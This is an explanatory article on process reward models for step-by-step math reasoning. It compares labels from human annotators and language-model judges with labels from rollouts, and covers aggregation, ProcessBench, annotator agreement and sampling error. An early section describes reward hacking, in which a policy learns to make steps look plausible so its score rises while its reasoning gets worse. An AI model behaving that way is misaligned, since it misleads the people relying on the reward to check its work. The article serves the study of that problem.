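# Process Reward Models Trained on Annotated Steps or on Rollouts: Cost, Noise and Reward Hacking

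## What a process reward model scores, and the two kinds of label it learns from

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that reads a problem and a step-by-step solution and scores each step. A *step* is one unit of the written solution, usually a line or a paragraph. The older and simpler *outcome reward model* (ORM) gives the whole solution a single score. The solutions come from a large language model, a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers call this model the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. Most work on PRMs concerns mathematics, where a program can check the final answer.

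Scoring each step is useful because bad reasoning can still reach a right answer. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from grade-school arithmetic. A man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the task is to find how many masks he uses in two days. The model's solution claimed that "there are 2 days in a day" but arrived at the correct answer, 12. Grading by final answers would reward that solution. In the same experiments, a policy that learned only from final answers had nearly the same final-answer error rate (23.5%) as one that imitated worked solutions (22.3%). But among the problems with right answers, the reasoning contained at least one bad step in 19.8% of cases for the first policy and 11.4% for the second. These figures are noisy, and the 19.8% could be anything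 from 7.9% to 31.7% depending on whether one rater or both had to object.

Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, had people mark the first major mistake in 1,560 model-written solutions and trained a PRM on the marks. The answers it picked were wrong 14.1% of the time, barely better than the 14.8% for an ORM. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), at OpenAI, then collected far more human labels on harder competition problems (the dataset PRM800K), and their PRM clearly outperformed an ORM. Human labels on that scale are expensive. In December 2023, Wang, Li and colleagues replaced the human annotators in *Math-Shepherd* with *rollouts*, in which a language model continues the solution from a given step several times and a program counts how often the answer is right.

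### What the scores are for

In *best-of-N* sampling, the policy writes N solutions to the same problem and the reward model picks the one with the highest score, leaving the policy unchanged. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to make highly scored text more likely. An ORM can give only one reward, at the end, so the training algorithm has to work out which of twenty lines led to it. A PRM gives a reward after every line. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the reward for step t at log qₜ, where qₜ is the PRM's probability that the step is correct. A step with a score of 0.95 then receives a reward of about −0.05, and a step with a score of 0.1 receives about −2.3.

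The two uses can be combined. In one experiment by Uesato and colleagues, the policy generated 96 candidates for each next step, the PRM chose one, and the policy later trained on the finished solutions.

Training a policy against a score risks *reward hacking*, in which the policy raises its reward without improving the quality the designers wanted to measure. If a PRM gives high scores to steps that merely look plausible, the policy can learn to sound correct while its reasoning gets worse.

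### How a PRM learns from labels

A PRM is usually a pretrained language model in which a small classifier that outputs a number between 0 and 1 replaces the part that predicts the next token. The input is a solution with a separator after each step, and the model produces one score at each separator. Because the model reads from left to right, the score of step 3 depends only on the problem and steps 1 to 3, so a PRM can also score an unfinished solution. Some newer PRMs write a critique before they give the score, which makes them slower to run (Liu, Xu and colleagues' 2025 survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*).

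Training requires solutions in which every step i carries a label yᵢ, in the simplest case 1 for good and 0 for bad. If rᵢ is the model's score for the step, training minimises the cross-entropy loss:

L = −Σᵢ [ yᵢ log rᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − rᵢ) ]

For a step labeled 1, only the first term remains. A score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss and a score of 0.1 adds 2.30, so confident mistakes increase the loss the most. An ORM can train on the same formula, with one label for the whole solution.

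The score that minimises this loss over many similar steps is the average of their labels, so the meaning of the score depends on the labels. The score approaches the probability that a step is valid if the labels mark whether steps are valid, or the frequency with which a model went on to finish the problem correctly if the labels measure that instead.

PRM builders use both kinds of label. An *annotation-based PRM* learns from labels that a person or an *LLM judge* assigned by reading the step. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to assess whether each step is correct. A *rollout-based PRM* learns from the counts that rollouts produce. The model that generates the rollouts is the *completer*, which may be the policy itself or a different model.

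### Step correctness and step value

An annotator judges *step correctness*, which is whether a step is valid given the problem and the steps before it. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls a step erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what precedes it. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) told its annotators to look for wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts, and missing conditions or justifications. Step correctness does not depend on what comes after the step, or on who writes it.

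After the first error, it is harder to define a correct step. Suppose a step finds x = 2 when the true value is x = 3. The next step may apply valid algebra to the wrong number, and it is hard to say whether that step is correct. Labels therefore usually describe the solution so far instead of the isolated step. The label cₜ is 1 if steps 1 to t contain no error, and 0 otherwise. Once c drops to 0 it stays there, because later steps don't remove the earlier error. The position of the first error therefore determines every label in a solution with T steps. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) sets this position to T + 1 when there is no error.

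*Step value* is a probability about the future. For a problem x, the steps s₁ to sₜ and a completer μ:

V(sₜ) = P(final answer is right | x, s₁, …, sₜ, μ)

This is the value function of reinforcement learning, and it also applies outside mathematics. *AgentPRM* (2025) trains a PRM on such values for agents that take a series of actions toward a goal. Nobody can observe V directly, so practitioners estimate it from N rollouts. If k of them reach the right answer, the *soft label* is k/N. The *hard label* is usually 1 if k is at least 1, and 0 otherwise.

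V depends on the completer μ as well as the text, so changing the completer changes V even if the solution stays the same. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the same probability without naming a completer, which makes it look like a property of the text alone.

Papers use the name "process reward model" for models of either quantity, and some labels mix the two. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to mark a step if its information was wrong, or if reaching the solution would require undoing the step. The second condition depends on what can follow the step, even though a human assigns the label.

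### One problem, eight rollouts

A small invented case shows how far the two can come apart. The problem is to find the smaller solution of x² − 4x − 21 = 0. The solutions are 7 and −3, so the right answer is −3. Take two possible opening steps:

- "Factor the left side: (x + 7)(x − 3) = 0." This is wrong, since the brackets multiply out to x² + 4x − 21.
- "Complete the square: (x − 2)² = 25." This is right.

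Suppose a weak completer writes eight rollouts from each step. It sometimes checks its answer by substitution, and it always leaves out the negative square root. From the wrong factoring, it answers −7 in five rollouts. In the other three, it substitutes −7 into the equation, gets 56 instead of 0, factors again correctly and answers −3. From the correct square, it writes x − 2 = 5 and answers 7 in all eight rollouts. Substitution doesn't catch this error because 7 is a solution, though not the smaller one.

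A strong completer remembers both roots and nearly always checks its work. The counts might then be:

| Opening step | Valid? | Weak completer | Strong completer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x + 7)(x − 3) = 0 | No | 3 of 8 right: soft 0.375, hard 1 | 7 of 8 right: soft 0.875, hard 1 |
| (x − 2)² = 25 | Yes | 0 of 8 right: soft 0, hard 0 | 8 of 8 right: soft 1, hard 1 |

If the labels are read as judgments of correctness, the hard label on the factoring is a *false positive* (a wrong step labelled right), and the weak completer's label on the square is a *false negative* (a right step labelled wrong). The strong completer removes the false negative but makes the false positive look more convincing. As estimates of value, though, the same labels are correct, because the weak completer is more likely to reach the right answer from the wrong factoring than from the square.

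How much this matters depends on the problems, and on grade-school arithmetic the two quantities stay close. Uesato and colleagues trained their ORM to predict, after every step, whether that solution would end in the right answer, which is in effect learning value from a single continuation. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it had trained on only 77%. The team suspected that recognising a sound step is easier for the model than working out the answer, and warned that the result may not hold in domains where bad steps often lead to good answers.

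Harder mathematics is such a domain. Zheng and colleagues had experts read model-written solutions that reached the correct final answer. The experts found a flawed step in 3.5% of these solutions on grade-school problems (GSM8K), 18.8% on the competition set MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH.

### From step scores to one score per solution

Best-of-N needs one number per solution. The *aggregation* is the rule that computes this number from the step scores. Common choices are the product, the minimum, the mean and the last step's score.

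Lightman and colleagues defined the score of a solution as the probability that every step is correct, and computed it as a product. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, derive such a product from the chain rule of probability:

P(no error) = P(step 1 right) × P(step 2 right | step 1 right) × … × P(step T right | steps 1 to T − 1 right)

The steps need not be independent, because each factor is conditional on the earlier steps. A PRM estimates these factors if its training labels stop at the first error, because every step it trains on then follows only correct steps. In reinforcement learning, the rewards log qₜ sum to the logarithm of the product.

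Multiplying the step scores penalises longer chains a little. Ten steps at 0.98 give 0.82, and twenty give 0.67. Taking the minimum mostly avoids this, and one error still gives the whole chain a low score. Lightman and colleagues found hardly any difference between the two rules. Averaging is riskier for correctness scores, since nineteen steps at 0.99 and one at 0.01 still average 0.94.

Values should not be multiplied this way, because V after step 1 and V after step 2 are two forecasts of the same event, a right final answer, and the later one already takes into account everything the earlier one was based on. Multiplying them is like multiplying Monday's and Tuesday's forecasts of rain on Saturday. Suppose a PRM gives one solution the values 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 and 1.0, as might happen when a hard problem is gradually solved, and gives another 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. The products are 0.054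 and 0.065, so the product rule ranks the second solution higher even though it looks likely to be wrong. Taking the minimum gives the same ranking. Multiplying the ratios between successive values does make sense, but everything cancels except the last value divided by the starting one.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, therefore recommend using the last step's score for rollout-based PRMs, and admit that this departs from a PRM's original purpose. Once the last step has stated the answer, the true value is either 0 or 1, and a model that estimates this value does the same job as an ORM. Wang and colleagues had used the minimum step score for their rollout-based PRM, citing Lightman and colleagues, whose scores measured something different.

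### How ProcessBench measures error-finding

ProcessBench tests whether a PRM can find the mistake in a solution, whereas best-of-N tests it by the answers it selects. The benchmark contains 3,400 model-written solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Zheng and colleagues first had a language model redo the paragraph breaks, because some solutions were split into fragments and others put several inferences in one paragraph. Experts in doctoral-level mathematics then marked the earliest wrong step in each solution, or marked the solution as flawless. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three annotators out of at most five agreed, and discarded about 30% of solutions.

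To take the test, a PRM scores every step, and the first step below a threshold counts as its answer. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.5. If no step falls below it, the prediction is "no error". On flawed solutions the model gets credit only for naming the exact step. *ProcessBench F1* is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed and on flawless solutions. On the GSM8K part, a 7-billion-parameter PRM from Zhang, Zheng and colleagues reached 72.0% on the flawed solutions and 96.4% on the flawless ones:

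F1 = 2 × 72.0 × 96.4 / (72.0 + 96.4) = 82.4

The plain average would be 84.2. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower score. A model that passes everything scores 0 and 100, so its harmonic mean is zero.

This test uses expert labels of correctness, which a rollout-based PRM was not trained to predict. Even perfect estimates of value would misclassify some steps. In the algebra problem, a threshold of 0.5 rejects both opening steps, including the valid one, when the values come from the weak completer, and accepts both, including the wrong factoring, when they come from the strong completer.

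## Labels from human annotators and from language-model judges

The direct way to label whether steps are correct is to have someone read them. Lightman and colleagues had people do this for PRM800K, and a later team's prompt for an LLM judge repeats parts of their labelling rules almost word for word.

### How people labelled PRM800K

The problems came from MATH, and a model fine-tuned from GPT-4 wrote the solutions with one step per line. Labellers marked each step as positive, neutral or negative. A positive step is correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify, and it moves towards the solution. A neutral step meets the first three conditions but makes no progress, for example because it restates the problem. All other steps are negative.

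This definition comes from the paper's appendix. The main text describes neutral labels as a way to handle ambiguity, such as when a suggestion is poor but technically valid. The discrepancy probably did little harm, because the PRM learned to predict all three labels and the team could decide later whether to count neutral steps as good or bad. The team got the best results by counting them as good.

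PRM800K's labellers marked a step as bad if it was wrong, led into an obvious dead end or went in circles. They also had instructions to spend no more than about 30 seconds checking a step, and to mark it as bad if they would need pencil and paper, so a correct step that skips too much algebra gets the same label as a wrong one. A PRM trained on these labels learns to recognise steps that are correct, easy to check and sensible, which is a slightly stricter standard than correctness.

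In one entry in the dataset, the problem is to find the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The first two steps state the goal and propose factoring both numbers, and the labeller marked each step as neutral. The third step wrongly factors 200,000 as 2⁵ × 10⁴, which equals 320,000, so the labeller marked it as negative and then rated four alternatives. The remaining thirteen steps of the original solution have no labels.

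Labellers who stop at the first error don't have to judge steps that build on a mistake. The effort is also comparable to grading whole solutions, since a person who can't rely on a known answer has to look for the first mistake anyway. In this project, labellers saw the correct final answer, which could alert them to their own misunderstandings, but not a worked solution, which the team worried would bias them towards one method.

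The work had two phases. In the first, labellers rated several candidate next steps at every point and wrote their own if all of them were bad. This was slow, and solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made no progress. The phase produced only about 40,000 labels, or 5% of the final dataset. In the second phase, the model wrote complete solutions, and labellers worked through each one until they reached an error. The team mostly picked solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from the current PRM, a form of active learning. Only 13.2% of the solutions in this phase ended correctly, compared with 85.1% in the first. Even so, 74.1% of the labelled steps were correct, because a failed solution usually starts with some good steps.

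Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. After they removed the labels that served as quality checks and those from steps that labellers could not complete, about 800,000 labels remained, on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

For the quality checks, researchers marked which steps in a set of solutions a labeller could reasonably call incorrect. Before the second phase, every labeller labelled 30 of these solutions and had to agree with the researchers at least 75% of the time. The second phase ran in ten rounds, and in each round the team randomly mixed another 10 to 20 check problems into the normal work. It dropped labellers whose quality fell too far and used common mistakes as teaching material.

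The 75% threshold was an entry requirement, so it does not measure the accuracy of the finished labels. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VersaPRM*, put that accuracy at around 80%, but their source is a GitHub discussion thread, so the figure is only a rough guide.

### Where careful annotators disagree

Two people can follow the same instructions carefully and still label a step differently. For example, a solution to the problem of finding the last digit of 2^10000 might begin by listing 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and so on. The first few steps help because they reveal a repeating pattern in the last digit, but after a while further steps add nothing. PRM800K's instructions allowed labellers to switch from positive to neutral anywhere between 2⁶ and 2¹⁰, so two labellers could disagree about a step without either being mistaken. These disagreements add noise to the labels if a team counts neutral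 as bad, but not if it counts neutral as good.

Small gaps in justification cause more trouble, since they can move the first error. Suppose a solution to x² + x = 0 has these steps:

- The equation is equivalent to x(x + 1) = 0.
- If x is not 0, dividing by x gives x + 1 = 0.
- The answer is x = −1.

The solution has lost the root x = 0. PRM800K's labellers were supposed to accept the second step, because nothing in it is false, and reject the third as incomplete. ProcessBench's expert annotators used a definition of error that includes missing conditions and justifications, so one of them could reasonably have rejected the second step for ignoring x = 0. The two annotators would then give the second step opposite labels, even though both would agree that the solution is flawed.

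A step that reasons correctly from an earlier error is also hard to label. In mathematics, most teams avoid the problem by discarding everything after the first error. *PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) instead labels every step, because its policy answers questions by searching a copy of Wikipedia and can follow a failed search with a good one. PRMBench, a benchmark described in *GPRM* (2026), also requires a model to find all the wrong steps, not just the first. Any scheme that labels steps after the first error needs a rule for valid deductions from false premises, and the choice of rule changes the labels.

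Labels also depend on where a solution is divided into steps. If each inference has a 5% chance of being wrong, a step with four inferences has a 19% chance of containing an error. The same reasoning written in longer paragraphs therefore gets a larger share of negative labels, and those labels locate errors less precisely. Redrawing the step boundaries carries a small risk of changing the solution's content. When Zheng and colleagues used a model to do this for ProcessBench, it altered the content of fewer than 0.5% of solutions, and they dropped any whose final answer had changed.

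### How often annotators agree

ProcessBench reports the most detailed data on human agreement about where errors occur. Its expert annotators had passed a qualifying exam, but competition problems they did not know how to solve still slowed them down and lowered the quality of their annotations. Zheng and colleagues therefore gave them reference solutions, which PRM800K's labellers did not have.

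A solution was included in the benchmark only if three experts, out of at most five, gave the same verdict. The table shows how often the first three experts all agreed on the included solutions.

| Problem set | Flawed solutions | Flawless solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 80.1% |

Experts agree less often as the problems get harder. They also find it much easier to agree that a solution is flawless than to agree on where a flawed one goes wrong.

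These figures overstate agreement because they exclude the roughly 30% of solutions that the team discarded, mostly for lack of agreement. The first three experts were unanimous on 66% of the solutions the team kept, but on only about 46% of all solutions. In under 1% of solutions, the experts agreed that every step was right although the final answer was wrong. Most of these were for olympiad-level problems. Either the reference answer was mistaken or several experts missed the same error.

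The 46% figure reflects a demanding test, which requires annotators to agree on the exact location of the first error. If one expert puts the first error in a nine-step solution at step 4 and another puts it at step 5, they disagree by ProcessBench's standard. But if they compare labels step by step, counting every step from the first error onwards as bad, they differ only on step 4 and agree on 89% of the steps. Agreement per step will therefore look much higher than agreement per solution, even for the same pair of annotators.

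Raw agreement also looks good when most labels are the same. About 73% of the labelled steps in PRM800K are correct, so someone who marked every step as correct without reading it would agree with about 73% of the labels. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if both annotators assigned labels at random, each at their usual rates. Perfect agreement gives κ = 1. For the person who doesn't read the steps, pₒ and pₑ are both 0.73, so κ is 0. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judge models on MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot answers, and found that a judge with 85% raw agreement has a κ of only about 0.48.

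### How a language-model judge labels steps

An LLM judge gets much the same material as a human labeller: the problem, the numbered steps of a solution, and an explanation of what to look for. In Zheng and colleagues' version, the judge comments on each step in turn, then gives the number of the first wrong one, or −1 if it finds no error. A program can then turn this number into step labels.

In one example, the problem is to find the n between 0 and 180 that satisfies cos n° = cos 568°. A solution by Qwen2-7B-Instruct correctly reduces 568° to 208° in its first two paragraphs, but the third contains the incorrect identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ). The judge, QwQ-32B-Preview, accepted the first two paragraphs and tested the identity with θ = 30°. The two sides had opposite signs, so the judge marked the third paragraph as the first error, as the human experts had.

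A judge's verdict can change from one run to the next, so Zheng and colleagues ran each open-weight judge eight times and took the most common answer. Voting removes occasional errors, but not errors that the judge makes on most runs.

Language-model judges can label far more data than people can. Zhang and colleagues, at Alibaba's Qwen team, had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct check every step in a set of 860,000 samples. Zeng and colleagues extended the method beyond mathematics to multiple-choice questions in 14 fields, such as law, biology and history. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 solutions to each question, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct judged them. The prompt told the judge to rate each step good, OK or bad, using criteria adapted from PRM800K, including the rule that a step is bad if it is hard to verify. The judge, which was also given the correct answer, found an error in 47,163 of the 84,098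 solutions.

The resulting PRM helped most in fields far from mathematics. In law, weighting each vote by the PRM's score gained 7.9% over plain majority voting, while a mathematics PRM gained 1.3%. This is mainly evidence for training on varied subjects, since the experiment did not compare different ways of labelling the same solutions.

Some judges also get a full reference solution. In *SPARE* (Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, 2026), the judge first identifies which reference steps are relevant to the step in question, then explains whether the step is right, and finally labels it. It does this for the whole solution in one pass. The matching must be flexible because a solution may combine two reference steps into one or split one into several. About 20% of the steps that the team labelled by hand had to be compared with more than one other step. The method can in principle accept a valid alternative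 route, but its labels depend on how good the reference is.

*PRO-Step* uses a different standard of correctness for its judge, QwQ-32B, because a search-based answer has to rest on evidence. Kim and colleagues instructed the judge to ignore its own knowledge and to treat any claim the retrieved documents didn't support as a hallucination. They also made "bad" the default, so a step had to contribute something to count as good. The judge labelled 109,664 steps, 64.1% of them as good.

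Some qualities, such as how engaging a tutor's explanations are, have no right answer to put in the judge's prompt. For these, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, first calibrate the judge on a few human ratings. When continuations are easy to generate, they sample several and label the step by whether the judge rates most of them favourably. A tutoring conversation needs a real student to continue it, so there the judge rates the unfinished conversation directly. This saves effort but makes the labels noisier, and they recommend combining several judges where possible.

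### How well judge labels hold up

Most audits of judge labels are small, and the people who built the judge usually carry them out. Zeng and colleagues checked 90 solutions by hand. They agreed with the judge on 83% of the solutions it had passed and 70% of those it had flagged, and they estimate from this that about 75% of the dataset has correct labels. The estimate counts whole solutions, so the share of correct step labels is probably higher.

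Rizvi and colleagues compared their judge with hand labels on 56 solutions to MATH problems and 30 to GSM8K problems. The judge was a small model, Llama-3-8B, prompted with a reference solution and five worked examples. It labelled 76.2% of the MATH steps and 87.5% of the GSM8K steps correctly.

For *PRO-Step*, Kim and colleagues relabelled 50 trajectories themselves and agreed with the judge on 84% of the steps. They also had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, relabel 500 steps under the same rules. The two models agreed on 80.6% of the steps, with a kappa of 0.61. The team calls this substantial agreement, and 0.61 is exactly where that category begins on the usual scale. The average hides large differences between types of step:

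| Type of step | Steps audited | Agreement | Kappa | Share of all labelled steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 200 | 91.0% | 0.82 | 28.3% |
| Search | 249 | 77.1% | 0.52 | 71.2% |
| Reasoning | 50 | 56.0% | 0.12 | 0.5% |

On reasoning steps, the two models did little better than chance. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the subjectivity of judging whether a thought adds useful information, and point out that their system relies mostly on the labels for answers and searches. Both points are fair, but with only 50 steps in the sample, the true kappa could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.15 to 0.4.

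But nearly every step in mathematics is a reasoning step, so the overall kappa of 0.61 is a poor guide to how reliable labels on proofs would be. The 0.82 on answer steps is also weaker evidence than it looks, because QwQ-32B's prompt included the correct answer. This part of the audit also compares two models, which can agree and both be wrong.

A better result comes from *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026). Its judge, GPT-OSS-20B, decides whether a solution satisfies each item on a checklist and names the step responsible. Two of the paper's authors did the same for 664 items and agreed with the judge on 89.3% of them, with a kappa of 0.76. When both named a step, it was the same one 80.7% of the time. Specific checklist items may be easier to judge than the general question of whether a step is correct.

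Locating an error is harder for judges than labelling steps one at a time, just as it is for people. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests judges on agents that use tools. When the tasks changed from HotPotQA, whose questions require combining facts, to the more complex GAIA, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on individual steps fell by 2.9 points, while its accuracy at finding the first error fell by 16.8 points. A team that reports only step accuracy could miss most of the decline.

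### The errors a judge adds

Small changes to the prompt can produce very different labels. Zeng and colleagues removed the correct answer and the definitions of good, OK and bad steps from their prompt, then ran the judge again. On the solutions it had originally passed, agreement with the human check fell from 83% to 7%. People had judged most of those solutions to be fine, so the judge must now have been finding errors in nearly all of them. On the solutions it had originally flagged, agreement fell only from 70% to 62%. Because the team removed both pieces of information at once, the experiment can't show which mattered more.

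The best way to prompt a judge also depends on the model and the task. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which tests reasoning about sound recordings, adding worked examples to the prompt raised Gemma-4-E4B's score by 12.4 points, but some older and weaker models did better without them. Letting a model reason before it answers usually helps, and in *AgentProcessBench* it raised Qwen3-8B's step accuracy by 6.1 points. However, GPT-5.2-Chat beat the reasoning version of the same model on conversations with several rounds of tool use. A change of judge or task is therefore a reason to repeat the audit.

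A second problem is leniency, which means passing wrong steps. Among steps that needed comparison with only one other step, the judge in *SPARE* recognised 84% of the correct ones but only 70% of the wrong ones. Rizvi and colleagues also labelled these steps with rollouts, which recognised 67% of the correct ones and 85% of the wrong ones. Overall accuracy on MATH doesn't reveal this difference, because it was almost the same for the two methods, at 76.2% and 76.4%. Leniency was milder in *PRO-Step*, where QwQ-32B accepted 274 of the audited steps and Claude Opus 4.7 accepted 255, even though "bad" was the default.

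Lenient labels do the most damage on flawed solutions that reach the right answer, because checking the final answer doesn't reveal the error. Zhang and colleagues checked correct answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct by hand and found faulty steps behind 5.1% of them on GSM8K and 43.4% on Omni-MATH. A judge given the right answer might treat a match as evidence that the reasoning is sound, which would be wrong for more than two in five of these Omni-MATH solutions. In the prompt experiment in *VersaPRM*, the judge became far stricter without the answer, which is consistent with this concern. But the people who checked its work mostly agreed with the more lenient verdicts, so in that case providing the answer seems to have helped more than it hurt.

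The third problem is that a judge can make the same mistakes as the policy. Suppose both have learned the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ) from similar training data. If the policy uses it in a step and the judge approves that step in all eight runs, the wrong label looks certain. Judges and policies are often related models. In *VersaPRM* both were Llama models, and in *SPARE* the same pretrained model served as both. But QwQ-32B-Preview caught this error in a solution by another Qwen model, so models from the same family do not always make the same mistakes.

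There is little direct evidence on how common such blind spots are. A proper test would compare how many errors a judge misses in solutions by its own family and by unrelated models, on equally difficult problems. The *VersaPRM* and *PRO-Step* audits each covered solutions from a single policy, so neither allows this comparison. The closest evidence comes from *Reasoning Jury* (2026), which combined the verdicts of several models. The gain came mostly from catching errors that individual judges had missed, so different models miss different errors at least some of the time. Skill at solving problems also only partly predicts skill at judging solutions. In *AudioProcessBench*, the two were correlated overall, but some models were exceptions.

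Stronger judges make fewer of all these errors. On ProcessBench in 2024, GPT-4o had an average F1 of 61.9, while o1-mini, an early reasoning model, reached 87.9. *Reasoning Jury* used Hard2Verify, a newer and harder benchmark for finding flawed steps, and scored judges with a balanced F1 over individual steps. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69.5, and GLM-5.2, the best open-weight judge, scored 69.4. Each score is based on only about 200 solutions, so the order of the models below GPT-5.4 is uncertain. The two benchmarks use different problems and metrics, so their scores are not directly comparable. The gaps between judges on the same benchmark do show that the choice of judge can matter as much as the choice of prompt.

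### Process reward models that write a critique

A judge can work through a step before scoring it, for example by testing an identity with θ = 30°, whereas a standard PRM must score the step as soon as it reaches the end. Zheng and colleagues think this difference is why prompted judges did better than most PRMs at finding errors. Several teams have since trained PRMs that write out their reasoning before scoring, which in effect makes them small specialised judges. GenPRM (2025) is an early example.

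Kim and colleagues built theirs by training an 8-billion-parameter model on everything that QwQ-32B wrote, explanations as well as labels. For a question q and the steps s up to step t, let v be the judge's explanation and r its label. The loss is:

L = −E[ log π(v | q, s₁…sₜ) + log π(r | q, s₁…sₜ, v) ]

Here π is the probability that the PRM assigns to a piece of text, and E is the average over the training data. The first term trains the PRM to write the explanation, and the second trains it to give the label that follows from that explanation. Given a new step, the trained PRM writes an explanation and then outputs 1 or 0.

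This loss doesn't measure whether the explanation is right. If the judge rejected a good step for a bad reason, the PRM learns both the verdict and the reason. Two other systems from 2025, ThinkPRM and R-PRM, filter the explanations. As Rizvi and colleagues describe them, a stronger model writes the explanations, and the builders keep only those whose verdicts match the human labels in PRM800K. This removes many mistakes, but it again requires human labels, which don't exist in most fields. It also tests only the verdict, so an explanation that reaches the right verdict through faulty reasoning can still pass.

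In *PRO-Step* the PRM helped choose training examples for the policy. The system explored many sequences of searches and answers, and ranked each step by how well its continuations turned out plus 0.3 times the PRM's verdict. Averaged over five benchmarks, the trained policy gave exactly the right answer to 34.5% of questions, compared with 32.7% without the PRM's verdict. Kim and colleagues see this as proof that the PRM adds useful information, but a weight of 1.0 gave 33.4%, and a weight of 0.5 gave 31.4%, which is worse than using no PRM. There is no obvious reason why a middle value should be the worst, so a difference of a point or two may be mostly chance.

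The written critiques were harder to use. When Kim and colleagues used them to generate improved trajectories and then trained the policy on the results, the share of exactly right answers dropped by 10.7 points. They attribute the drop to the rewritten trajectories no longer resembling the way the policy searches and reasons on its own.

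## How rollouts produce a step label

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang and colleagues define the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". Their labels therefore estimate a step's value, and they accept that this makes the labels somewhat noisy.

### The *Math-Shepherd* procedure

To get solutions to label, the team trained 7- and 13-billion-parameter models on the GSM8K and MATH training problems, sampled 15 solutions per problem from each model and removed duplicates. This left about 170,000 solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. The completer was LLemma-7B, a mathematics model that the team had fine-tuned on MetaMATH, an expanded set of training problems.

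To label a solution, a program splits it into steps and gives the completer the problem and step 1. The completer writes N = 8 continuations, each ending in a final answer, and the program compares these answers with the known one. It then repeats the process with steps 1 and 2, then with steps 1 to 3, and so on to the end of the solution. If a₁, …, a_N are the final answers from step i and a* is the known answer, the soft and hard labels are:

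soft: yᵢ = (1/N) Σⱼ 1[aⱼ = a*]

hard: yᵢ = 1 if aⱼ = a* for at least one j, and 0 otherwise

The term 1[aⱼ = a*] equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. An invented five-step solution might produce these counts:

| Step | Right answers out of 8 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.625 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.625 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

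The success rate drops sharply at step 4, so the first error is probably there. But the hard label stays at 1 if even one rollout succeeds, so the hard labels put the first error at step 5.

Wang and colleagues trained on hard labels mainly for convenience, because the PRM could then be an ordinary language model that predicts one of two special tokens, meaning "has potential" and "no potential". *SCOPE* (2025) uses cross-entropy for hard labels and squared error for soft ones. Both losses are lowest when the score equals the average label, so the choice of loss doesn't change what the score means.

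### Agreement with human labels

To check the method, Wang and colleagues labelled 160 steps from GSM8K solutions by hand. With LLaMA2-70B as the completer and four rollouts per step, the hard labels were right 86% of the time, compared with 85% for the smaller LLaMA2-13B. An alternative method, which tests whether a step follows from some step of a reference solution, was right at most 75.6% of the time.

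The check behind the 86% used a different completer from the *Math-Shepherd* dataset, half as many rollouts and problems easier than most of the dataset's, so the figure doesn't measure the dataset's accuracy, though it is often taken to. The check covered only 160 steps, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 81% to 91%. The completer had also trained on the problems in the check. When the team removed those problems from the completer's training data, its soft labels moved much further from the human ones.

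On harder problems the agreement is far lower. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard labels with human labels from PRM800K. Across seven Qwen2.5 completers with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, agreement ranged from 61% to 67%. The paper's accuracy and F1 figures imply that neither label makes up more than about 60% of the test set. Giving every step the more common label would therefore have scored between 50% and about 60%, not much worse than the rollouts.

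A better completer produces somewhat more accurate labels. In *Athena* (2025), with eight rollouts per step, Mistral-7B-Instruct labelled 78.2% of steps correctly and the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct labelled 83.4% correctly. Some of the remaining errors come from how completers behave, and others occur because a few random continuations give only a rough estimate.

### Sampling error in soft labels

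A rollout from a step with value p succeeds with probability p, so a single outcome has variance p(1 − p). Averaging N independent outcomes divides the variance by N. The standard error of a soft label is therefore:

SE = √( p(1 − p) / N )

For a step whose true value is 0.5, the standard error of the estimate is 0.18 with 8 rollouts and 0.06 with 64, so eight times as many rollouts reduce the error by a factor of only 2.8. With 8 rollouts, such a step gets a soft label of 0.25 or lower, or 0.75 or higher, 29% of the time. Zhang and colleagues call estimates from eight completions high-variance and relatively crude.

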